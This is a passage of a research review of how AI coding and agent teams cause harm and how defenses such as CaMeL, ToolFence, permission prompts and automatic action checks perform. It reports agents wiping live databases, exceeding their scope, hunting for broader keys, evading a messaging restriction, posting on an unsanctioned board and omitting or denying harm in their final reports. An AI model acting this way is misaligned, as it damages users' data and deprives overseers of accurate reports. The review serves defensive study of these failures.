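Neither group chat nor mutual critique gave any agent the specific job of making sure that the whole program was safe. The agents used the chat to settle how their parts fitted together and to flag problems, and the manager resolved disputes there. Mythos Preview's teams improved greatly with the chat, while Opus 4.6's didn't improve at all. In mutual critique, reviewers approved or rejected one part at a time, and a part can be correct even though the assembled program sends sick patients home. It didn't reliably help to tell the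 reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, to tell every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, or to have the programmers report concerns to the manager, who couldn't edit files.

Iyer's argument for named owners lacked evidence, and the safety lead's success comes close to providing it. The lead received a duty and the authority to carry it out, but no new access, since every programmer could already edit files in the shared workspace.

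The result is less general than the sepsis task suggests. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation. With Mythos Preview, the basic teams did 3 percentage points worse than the single agent, and with the other models they did 12 to 17 points worse. A safety lead alone closed only 1.5 points of the average 12.4-point gap, while the lead and document together closed 8.5. Diffusion of responsibility explained little of the difference. In a third experiment, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, though the gap between team and single agent was smaller to begin with for most of the newer models.

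A higher safety score doesn't always mean better decisions. A program that treated every patient would catch all the sepsis cases but fail badly on cost. The Mythos Preview team with both measures caught more cases than the single agent, probably because it was more cautious.

### What the effective rules had in common

The effective instructions tended to specify an action or test, when to stop and whom to ask, and to make one agent responsible. The rollback instructions did all of this in two sentences. Anthropic's 2025 rules named the forbidden acts but gave the model no alternative. The file-recovery rule offered a way to stop but left the model to interpret the limit. When every programmer was responsible for safety, no particular programmer had to do the final check.

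No experiment varied all of these features separately, and the studies used different models, some a year apart. Ying and colleagues removed the whole set of instructions at once, so their results can't show whether the ban or the permission to ask helped more. All of these experiments also took place in artificial settings. Researchers who restated rules in reconstructed incidents came closer to real use, as did OpenAI when it tested its production prompt and harness.

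Each feature also depends on the system around the model. A limit works only if the harness keeps it in the agent's view, an agent can stop only if the harness ends the run, and a safety lead needs tools to test and change the product. Lemkin's code freeze on Replit set a clear limit, but nothing in the harness supported it.

### Whether this applies to organizations of people

Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffusion of responsibility from studies of people, including experiments on bystanders in emergencies and Diane Vaughan's history of the Challenger disaster. Their results fit some of the evidence from hospitals, where the surgical checklist worked better with local project leaders than under Ontario's mandate.

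But people and agents may neglect a problem for different reasons. A bystander may fear embarrassment or take other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Developers train agents to follow their assignments closely, so a programmer agent that leaves another agent's file alone may be following its training. The agents in each team were also copies of one model, whereas a company's employees differ, so one may notice what the others miss.

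The safety lead in the experiment also had an unusually easy job, with no career to protect and no superior who would gain from overruling it. The people who asked AECL for an interlock on the Therac-25 understood the danger but couldn't make the company act. A test of whether responsibility works in a real company would need a manager who wants to ship the product and has the power to ignore the safety lead. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this, because they gave all their agents the same goals.

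The findings apply more directly to companies that run teams of agents. A company can reorganize a team of agents 30 times to find the safest arrangement before giving them real work, which it can't do with a department of people. It would need to repeat the test for each kind of job, because Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task.

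## Real incidents rebuilt as controlled experiments

Researchers can come closer to showing why a real incident happened by rebuilding it, running agents in it many times, and then removing the one thing that the incident report blames. An experiment on an invented task can't show this. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) did this for 96 incidents with a system called ROGUE-AI. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) had already replayed six incidents, but with a fixed program in place of the model. Such a replay can test a new safeguard, but not whether a model would make the same choice again.

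### What went wrong in 199 incidents

Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. AI agents did most of the searching, labeling and building, and models from different vendors checked one another's work. The agents compared the reports with the most detailed sources they could find and corrected 76 records. Two more records conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The researchers kept 199 verified incidents that an agent's own action had caused and that they could rebuild without training a model.

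Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused real-world harm. Most of the others were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products (89) or events in AI companies' own tests (28). The demonstrations don't represent the harmful incidents well. All but one demonstration involved an attacker, usually using prompt injection (hiding instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent reads). Of the 72 harmful incidents, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The most common harm was lost data.

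In 23 of the 72 cases, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy. Another 21 were caused by "unchecked authority", meaning the agent did roughly what someone had asked but took a drastic step that would have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower access in a human process. The agent went beyond the scope of its task in ten cases and broke an explicit rule in only seven.

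These counts seem to favor the architectural diagnosis partly because of how the incidents were labeled. Each incident got a single cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. No label covered an engineer who left a live key within the agent's reach or a manager who skipped a review. This labeling would have reduced Leveson's seven explanations of one keystroke near Cali to the one about the keystroke itself.

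The share of incidents without an attacker also depends on what a catalog includes. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 34 of the 81 cases (42%) in which generative AI agents acted and caused real harm had no attacker. In ROGUE-AI's catalog, the share is 86%. ROGUE-AI left out agents that served a malicious owner and counted attack campaigns separately, which probably explains much of the gap. Even at 42%, incidents without an attacker are common. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures during everyday use of coding agents.

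### The Replit deletion with and without a shared database

Wang and colleagues handle each incident report as a causal claim. The hazard, H, is the part of the environment that the report blames, and h is the harm. For a model M, the hazard's effect is the difference between two probabilities:

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

The "do" means that the researchers added or removed the hazard themselves instead of comparing situations that already differed. For example, GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 64 of 357 runs with a hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 runs without one (0.2%), an estimated effect of about 17.7 percentage points.

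Their running example is the Replit deletion, which the AI Incident Database also records as *Incident 1152*. In the rebuilt version, an agent works under a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives in a demo app is broken. The project's documentation mentions that testing and the live site share a database. The automated tests recreate the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the matched control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database, but the agent has the same freeze, task and reason to run the tests.

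The experiment does not exactly reproduce the Replit incident, in which the agent ran destructive commands after its queries returned no results. In the experiment, the loss is a side effect of an ordinary check.

After each run, a program inspects the database to decide whether the agent did harm. The agents' own accounts were not reliable enough for this. Across the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

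Agents built on five current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with the temporary one. The results with the shared database differed sharply between models. Neither of the two GPT models deleted anything, and GPT-5.6-luna had no deletions in 60 further runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three runs, so most of the deletions came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For this incident, switching to GPT-5.6-luna would have protected the data about as well as separating the databases.

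The absence of harm in the control runs gives little information about how safely agents behave. Before testing any model, Wang and colleagues ran a deliberately reckless script in each control and sent the build back for repair if the script could still do the harm. This made safety in the control close to guaranteed, as it was in the runs by Ying and colleagues in which agents lacked the forbidden tool. The control does show that the harm depended on the hazard. How often an agent does harm when the hazard is present is uncertain, and that rate is worth measuring.

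### How much depends on the model

Some incidents had more than one rebuilt version, for a total of 108 versions. The five models did harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. All five models did harm in 18 versions, none did in 51, and some but not all did in 39.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its attempts, but this headline figure includes later runs with older or weaker models and with revised versions. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced 57 of 108, or 53%.

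Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models only 2%. The 75% doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone, because a rebuilt incident includes the task and the instructions as well as the tools and access. These shares also depend on how varied the sample is, and Wang and colleagues chose incidents to be as different as possible, while their five models all date from about the same time.

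Using older models makes a bigger difference. The five models never reproduced the harm in 51 of the versions, but older or weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B produced it in 23 of those 51, with no changes to the versions. On a set of 63 versions, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. Better models have therefore removed some of these mistakes.

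Progress has been greatest on prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 runs that contained untrusted instructions, but caused harm in 26% of runs without an attacker. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 28% and 29%. All five models did much worse when the user had unknowingly asked the agent to install a malicious tool, causing harm in 49% to 73% of runs. A model can learn to distrust a strange order in an email, but it has fewer signs of danger to detect when the dangerous step is part of the task itself.

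A separate experiment also found that the model mattered less than its surroundings. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 harmless coding tasks with every combination of four harnesses and five models, and counted how often the agent did something nobody had authorized. The harness explained 56% of the variation, the model 21%, and particular pairings of the two the remaining 23%. GLM-5, for example, overstepped in 8% of runs in Claude Code and 57% in OpenHands.

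Two benchmarks from largely overlapping teams reached opposite conclusions about OpenHands. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found it the safest of four harnesses, with rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, while *SNARE* found it the worst of the same four, averaging 36%. *SNARE* steers its runs toward situations that provoke overstepping and also counts unexpected new or missing files. Both benchmarks found that the choice of harness matters a great deal, but a company couldn't use them to pick one because their rankings conflict.

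### Rules, warnings and safe methods

Wang and colleagues changed one element at a time to find out what would have stopped the agents. They tested each model only on the rebuilt incidents in which it had done harm in at least two of its three runs (7 to 11 incidents per model), so the rates in the table start high. The ranges cover the five models.

| Change | Runs with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
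| A neutral note after each tool's output | 83–98% |
| A safe method exists, but the task doesn't name it | 67–100% |
| The user's message restates the rule | 67–80% |
| A note after each tool's output states the hazard | 58–82% |
| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |
| A note after each tool's output states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |

Some incidents had no rule to restate or no safe method to test, so the rows don't all cover the same incidents. The neutral note was as long as the warning that stated the consequence, which rules out the possibility that any interruption would have worked.

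Restating the rule helped only a little, which seems to conflict with Ying and colleagues' finding that agents obeyed the rules once the summary included them. This is probably because their agents had lost a rule that they would otherwise have recognized as relevant. The agents in the rebuilt incidents could usually still read the rule but didn't connect it with what they were about to do, because running a set of tests doesn't look like changing live data.

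The transcripts fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol read 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool had already shown the agent evidence of the hazard, but the agent never named the hazard in its own text before acting.

A stated limit can work well when an agent can easily recognize the forbidden action. *Overeager Coding Agents* tested Claude Code on pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether they stated what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that statement and in none with it.

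The most effective change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the warning that included the consequence, which reduced harm to 1 run in 40. Harm still occurred in 58% of runs with a warning that gave only the fact. In the Replit version, the full warning was that the tests drop the production database. But whoever writes that warning must already know about the danger, and could separate the databases instead. Warnings are therefore most useful for hazards that a company can't remove quickly, or that a program can detect automatically, such as a command aimed at a live server.

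Warnings also work only if the model acts on them. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful runs, stopped each one at the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times, with one edit to what it had read. In 118 runs, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. The edits that worked most often removed the task's request or pressure for the harmful step (63 runs) or revealed a hazard the agent hadn't seen (53 runs). But in 42 runs, the model kept taking the step even when a warning came immediately before it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of these. Giving such a model more information is unlikely to help, so a company that uses one needs a limit that works whatever the model chooses.

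The results for safe methods resemble those for safer needles in hospitals. One rebuilt project included a command that ran the tests against a temporary database, but agents rarely chose a safe option like this unless the task named it. Even then, they did harm in 17% to 60% of runs. The matched controls removed the dangerous option.

### A message board that no agent had to use

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the first step of an incident in which OpenAI's test agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board before hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the real incident. In the experiment, 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in separate containers. Half couldn't finish because they lacked their decryption key, which they learned from a note had gone to another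 agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a message board, and no rule prohibited using it.

All 35 agents without a key read posts on the board, and 11 posted requests for their keys. The first post appeared 62 seconds after the first agent started. When the same line of the file listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

In another run, the researchers told 100 agents not to message other workers. Of the 50 agents without a key, 39 posted anyway. The instruction clearly failed to prevent posting, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it reduced posting at all. That run also included a sentence about scoring that was missing from the reports of the real incident and may have pushed the agents to finish. The run in which nobody posted had no rule against messaging, so its success came from the changed line alone.

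Deleting a line from a file is a weak limit because it hides the board but leaves it open. It was enough for Haiku 4.5 in a short experiment, but a more persistent agent might have found the board. Wang and colleagues advise keeping shared services out of a test sandbox altogether. None of the agents that held keys opened the board, so no keys were shared, and the experiment did not include the break-in that followed in the real incident.

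### Comparing defenses

The researchers also ran about half of the rebuilt incidents with defenses taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. The table pools results from the five models.

| Kind of defense | Examples | Runs with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | A rule in the agent's instructions, marks around untrusted text, a model that monitors actions | 26 of 198 (13%) |
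| Tool-layer checks | A list of allowed actions, an access key with narrower permissions, a spending cap | 26 of 730 (4%) |
| Approval by a simulated user | The action waits for a yes or no | 0 of 135 |
| Data-flow tracking | The system records where data came from and uses that to control where it can go | 0 of 141 |

Each of the four defenses ran on the incidents it suited, so the 13% and the 4% come from different situations. The two rows with no harm rest on about nine defended setups each, which the five models ran three times or slightly more. Some of those setups may have been harmless anyway, because the five models did no harm in 51 of the 108 versions even without a defense. When the researchers reworded or otherwise adapted attacks to get around a defense, some of the harm returned, mostly against tool-layer checks.

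The pooled rates conceal a large difference between models in how well instructions and labels worked. For the two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together, harm occurred in 5 of 120 runs with instructions or labels (4.2%) and in 16 of 442 with tool-layer checks (3.6%), which is no real difference. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash together, harm occurred in 21 of 78 runs with instructions or labels (27%) and in 10 of 288 with tool-layer checks (3.5%). Instructions and labels worked about as well as tool-layer checks for the models that followed them, but failed often for the other two. A company that changes models every few months, or lets its customers choose one, has a good reason to prefer tool-layer checks, because they worked equally well for both groups.

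One comparison did hold the incident constant. A user approves a tool whose description later changes to something harmful. When the harness stored the approval under the tool's name, harm followed in 15 of 16 runs. When it stored a digital fingerprint of the description and checked it before every use, harm followed in none of 16. Both versions had an approval step, but only the second detected that the tool had changed. Checking before every use applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

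### An approver who never gets tired

The approval step's perfect record depended on a simulated user that approved only actions requested in the task and never got bored or distracted. People did much worse in the randomized experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants who decided on actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%.

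Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an even worse result. A research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the permission prompts of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were not protecting their own projects, so people working on a live database may refuse more often. But they would have to refuse far more often for the simulated user to be a realistic stand-in.

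Requiring approval can also keep an agent from completing tasks. GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) without a defense but only 7 of 27 (26%) when the simulated user had to confirm actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent waited at the confirmation or that the user declined a necessary step. The model completed 18 of 27 tasks (67%) with data-flow tracking and 57 of 120 (48%) with tool-layer checks.

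Unlike GPT-5.6-luna, the other four models completed a larger share of tasks with approval than without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, completed 134 of 234 tasks (57%) without approval and 22 of 27 (81%) with it. Asking permission is unlikely to have made these models more capable, so the tasks with an approval step were probably easier. If so, the drop for GPT-5.6-luna may understate how much approval reduced its completion rate.

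### Commercial products and missing context

All of these runs used a simple harness that the researchers had written. As a check, they put ten rebuilt incidents, mostly deletions and unwanted uploads, through two commercial products. One was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other was OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.6-sol. Both ran unattended, without approval prompts.

Both products failed the same test in all three runs. In that test, Apple's iCloud service had moved documents online and left empty placeholders on the computer. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. The other nine incidents were also rebuilt as tests, and neither product did harm in its 27 runs of those tests. With so few runs, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in ten.

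In the Replit version, both products stopped under the code freeze and asked for permission. So the kind of instruction that Replit's agent ignored in 2025 worked on these agents in 2026, though each was tested in only three runs. The products' harnesses probably explain little of this result, because the same models did almost as well in the researchers' simple harness, where one caused harm in 3 of 30 runs and the other in 4 of 30.

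A rebuilt incident can only be as accurate as the report it is based on. Reports often describe the harmful command but not the conversation and tool outputs that led to it, so the researchers had to fill the gaps with neutral guesses. Twelve of the 108 versions never produced the reported harm with any model, mostly because this context was missing. In seven others, the control may have differed from the incident in more than the hazard. The catalog covers only publicly reported incidents.

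The most useful check on the guesswork was to have GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 of the incidents from their records without seeing the first versions. Harm occurred at almost the same rate, in 11 of 30 runs in one set and 11 of 33 in the other. But for 5 of the 11 incidents, the two sets disagreed about whether the harm would recur. The averages in this research are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single incident, including Replit's.

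Running the full set on another model costs between $0.54 and $47, so a company could afford to require it before every release. Better incident reports would make the test more accurate. Wang and colleagues say that reports seldom include the model's version, its instructions, the harness or the last tool output before the harmful action, all of which the company that ran the agent could find in its logs.

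## Designs that limit what an agent can do, and what they cost

Wang and colleagues measured how much harm got past each kind of defense. A company choosing among those defenses also needs to know which mistakes each one misses and how much useful work it blocks.

### One request and five limits

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and programmers often keep one copy on their own computer and another on a server they share with their team. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

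A narrower access key could have stopped this command. If the key doesn't permit deletion, the server refuses the command, whatever the model wrote. But some users want old branches removed from the server, and a key that permits this also lets the agent delete a branch that a colleague is using. A narrow key helps only if the agent can't find a broader one. In another case from the log, an agent got a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other keys.

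A sandbox would have given the agent its own copy of the project, so a mistaken deletion there would have done little harm. But to deliver finished work, the agent needs a connection to the shared server, which is outside the sandbox, and it can send the deletion command over the same connection. Tallam and Miller (2025) give a similar example in *Operationalizing CaMeL*: a sandbox won't stop an agent that is allowed to send email from emailing confidential data. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

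Another design checks each tool call before it runs. Claude Code does this with a second language model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the tools' outputs, which might contain an attacker's text. A fast first pass flags doubtful calls, and a slower second pass reconsiders those. The check would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. Anthropic reports that it also caught an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control.

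The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, though that sample is small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. After the check refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user, which limits how long an agent can search for a way around the check.

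An approval step shows the command to the user, the only person who knows what "old" meant. But if the prompt shows only a name pattern, even a careful user may not realize that it matches a colleague's work.

Finally, the team may be able to restore the deleted branches from a backup or from someone's local copy. Undoing an action works even when the key, the check and the user have all failed to prevent the damage. Anthropic relies on this for routine edits to files inside a project, which skip the check because people can review them in the version history. But nobody can undo an email or a leak, and a backup helps only if somebody notices the loss while the backup still exists.

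A permitted action on the wrong target is the hardest mistake for these limits to detect, and it was also the most common cause of real harm in Wang and colleagues' catalog. Another user in Anthropic's log asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Canceling jobs was part of the task, so the agent's key would have to permit it. Claude Code's check would block the deletion because the job might have belonged to someone else. The check can't verify the owner, though, because it never receives the search results.

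Engineers can reduce such mistakes by building the target into the tool. For example, a tool could delete only branches that the user created and has merged into the main project. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend this approach for the X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory. They would give an agent one tool that takes an image at a chosen location, instead of separate controls for the motors, shutters and detector. The tool enforces the operating limits, an operator can override the agent at any time, and a busy instrument rejects new commands. They also warn against accepting an agent's claim that it has approval in place of the authorization record. Their advice comes from experience with real instruments, but they don't report how many errors it prevented.

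### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted data can't change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects agents against prompt injection by controlling what untrusted data can influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to a particular colleague.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that finds the file, has it summarized and sends the summary to the colleague.
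2. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to tools that could send or change anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might, for instance, forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

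An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. Untrusted data can at most determine which existing steps run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". Unlike a filter that searches text for suspicious content, CaMeL doesn't depend on recognizing attacks.

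Agents with this protection complete fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate at 67% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss directly with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can fetch a second file if the first one shows that it's needed, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allows for it.

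To test security, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it. All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. The first agent correctly handled some text as untrusted data, then included it in a request to a second agent, which accepted the whole request as a trusted instruction. The researchers prove that if agents can pass along what their tools return, a team with even one untrusted source is vulnerable, however well each agent is protected. When they had agents send instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded, and the share of tasks completed by the two strongest models fell by less than one further percentage point.

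The 12.9% average covers models that differ widely. Without any defense, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. A company using CaMeL with GPT-5.5 would therefore have completed fewer tasks for no measurable gain in security on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that an attacker who adapts to the model might do better. Some recent models are also less resistant. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, 19% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and 5.8% succeeded when Codex reviewed its actions automatically. The value of CaMeL, like that of Fokou's validator, depends on how well the model resists attacks on its own.

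CaMeL also addresses a minority of the recorded harm, since most of the harmful incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalog had no attacker. It might still have helped in the original Replit incident, because a program fixed in advance would have prevented the agent from improvising commands after a query returned no results. It probably wouldn't have helped in Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, where any sensible plan would have included the tests that wiped the database. Peters-Gill and colleagues observed that when one CaMeL agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period, it sometimes returned data for a similar one, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

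### A cheaper successor

Tracking data also takes time. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the delay makes existing methods impractical for agents that must respond quickly. The most promising successor to CaMeL on both counts is the system Li, Cao and Xiao developed in *ToolFence* (2026).

ToolFence turns the user's request into a list of narrow permissions. If a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a billing company, the permission covers one $100 payment to that company. A fixed program checks every tool call against the list, so it blocks a payment to anyone else or a second payment to the same company. When the agent needs a step that the list doesn't cover, a separate language model decides whether to add a permission. This lets ToolFence finish tasks that CaMeL's fixed plan would not, but it makes part of the protection depend on a model's judgment.

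The table shows results for the model Qwen3-max. The last column comes from a different benchmark, in which an attack unfolds over many steps.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Successful long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 29.4% |

ToolFence lowered the share of tasks completed by 2 points, and CaMeL lowered it by 23. On a subset of runs, tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without a defense, and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL. However, Li and colleagues were testing their own system, ToolFence, and used fairly old models. CaMeL depends heavily on how well the model can plan, so a stronger model would probably narrow the gap. Nearly three in ten long attacks still succeeded against ToolFence.

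ToolFence checks the details of each call, so it can catch some actions on the wrong target if the request identifies the right one. It can't do this for a request like "Clean up old branches", which doesn't specify which branches to delete.

### How common built-in limits are

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects as of March 2026. About 17% ran the agent's commands directly on the user's computer with no isolation. Another 45% ran them in a separate process, which gives only partial protection. Another 31% used containers, which give the agent its own restricted files and network access, and the remaining 7% used a finer-grained sandbox.

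Every project that used containers also had a policy engine, a component that checks actions against explicit rules. Only 23% of the other projects had one, so the agents with the least isolation usually also lack a rule-based check. Teams that care about safety may build both, so the figures don't show that adopting containers leads to better rules.

The association is probably real, but its exact strength is uncertain. Wei reports that 89% of projects combined strong isolation with structured safety controls, which is impossible if strong isolation means containers and only 31% used them. AI agents also did much of the initial code reading, although researchers checked the evidence and re-examined 15 projects.

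Record-keeping was weaker than isolation. Two in five projects kept no record of security events, and only a quarter kept structured or tamper-evident ones. In Leveson's terms, many of these systems lack the feedback that would show when a limit has failed.

### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous. The experiment described earlier is better evidence. Its paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had stopped.

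Users also turn off the prompts. By June 2026, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Nearly half of users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules allowed almost any command. Many users had therefore made the limit ineffective without their employer deciding to accept the risk.

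Users do pay attention to some approval requests. When Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. They may have disliked the plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read it. An approval step is likely to work better when it is rare and concerns something the user understands. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers: reading ordinary data needs no confirmation, a change within the user's own files needs quick confirmation if it involves untrusted data, and an irreversible or external action needs approval from more than one source.

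Anthropic draws a different conclusion and has made the automatic check the default. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This supports the change, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

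### Why teams leave limits out

Many developers know which limits they should build. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed another 80. In the survey, 80.8% rated it effective to enforce high-risk restrictions outside the model's instructions, with measures such as narrow access, sandboxes and human authorization. Yet interviewees described teams that avoided safeguards because these might reduce performance. One said that, to save time, "we run with our eyes closed" and fix any problems afterwards.

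The interviewees had already seen such problems. In one incident, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost their instructions when their contexts overflowed, and a user's home directory was gone by the end. In another, an agent got around a restriction on broadcasting messages after nearly an hour of trying. The second incident shows that a built-in limit can fail if it has a flaw and nobody is watching the attempts.

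Limits can also become outdated. An interviewee said that mechanisms built for weaker models became "shackles" when better models arrived. This is a fair complaint about software that forces a capable model through steps it no longer needs. It applies less well to an access key with narrow permissions, which still protects a database from a good model's rare mistakes. But a developer who is removing obsolete workarounds may easily remove a useful safeguard too.

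Lyu and colleagues rely on what 20 interviewees told them, and 15 of those worked at large technology companies, so the interviews can't show how common the practice is. They do explain why people who agree about good design don't necessarily build it. The team that ships an agent benefits immediately from faster work, while the harm from a missing limit comes later and may fall on a customer. Accepting slower work in exchange for a safeguard is an organizational decision, even when the safeguard is purely technical.

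### Making mistakes cheap

Defenders of built-in limits reply that limits can also make an agent more useful. If they keep an agent's mistakes from doing much harm, a company can let it work for hours without supervision. Otherwise, the company must either watch every step or accept the risk.

Asking a reviewer to approve an agent's action is worthwhile when the time it can be expected to save is greater than the time it takes. The expected saving is the probability that the action is harmful, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the probability that the reviewer would stop it. Suppose that one database command in 1,000 is harmful, that losing the live database would mean 200 hours of work, and that each approval takes a minute. A perfect reviewer would save an average of 12 minutes per command (12,000 ÷ 1,000), so asking is clearly worthwhile. A reviewer who stops only 13.6% of harmful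 commands would save about 1.6 minutes, barely more than the minute spent on approval. If the agent works on a copy that takes an hour to restore, even a perfect reviewer saves less than four seconds per command. The company can then stop requiring approval for each command and have staff review changes only when they reach the live database.

There is some evidence that companies use this freedom. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, users of Claude Code's automatic check submit about 25% more code changes than other users, though this may be because the most active developers adopted it first. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the check because its engineers, tired of the prompts, were bypassing permissions entirely. For such a team, a less intrusive limit can be safer than a stricter one that people switch off.

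The argument is strongest for software, where copies are easy to make and most changes are reversible. It is much weaker for sending money, publishing data or moving laboratory equipment, because even good backups do little to reduce the loss. Du and colleagues therefore want an operator to approve any action that changes an instrument's state or can't be undone, even though this slows the work.

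## What the record of deployed agents shows

Tests show what a safeguard can do under known conditions, while incidents at companies that already use agents show which safeguards were missing, who got the blame and what, if anything, changed afterward. Three well-documented failures between December 2025 and April 2026 led to very different repairs.

### PocketOS and the key in the wrong file

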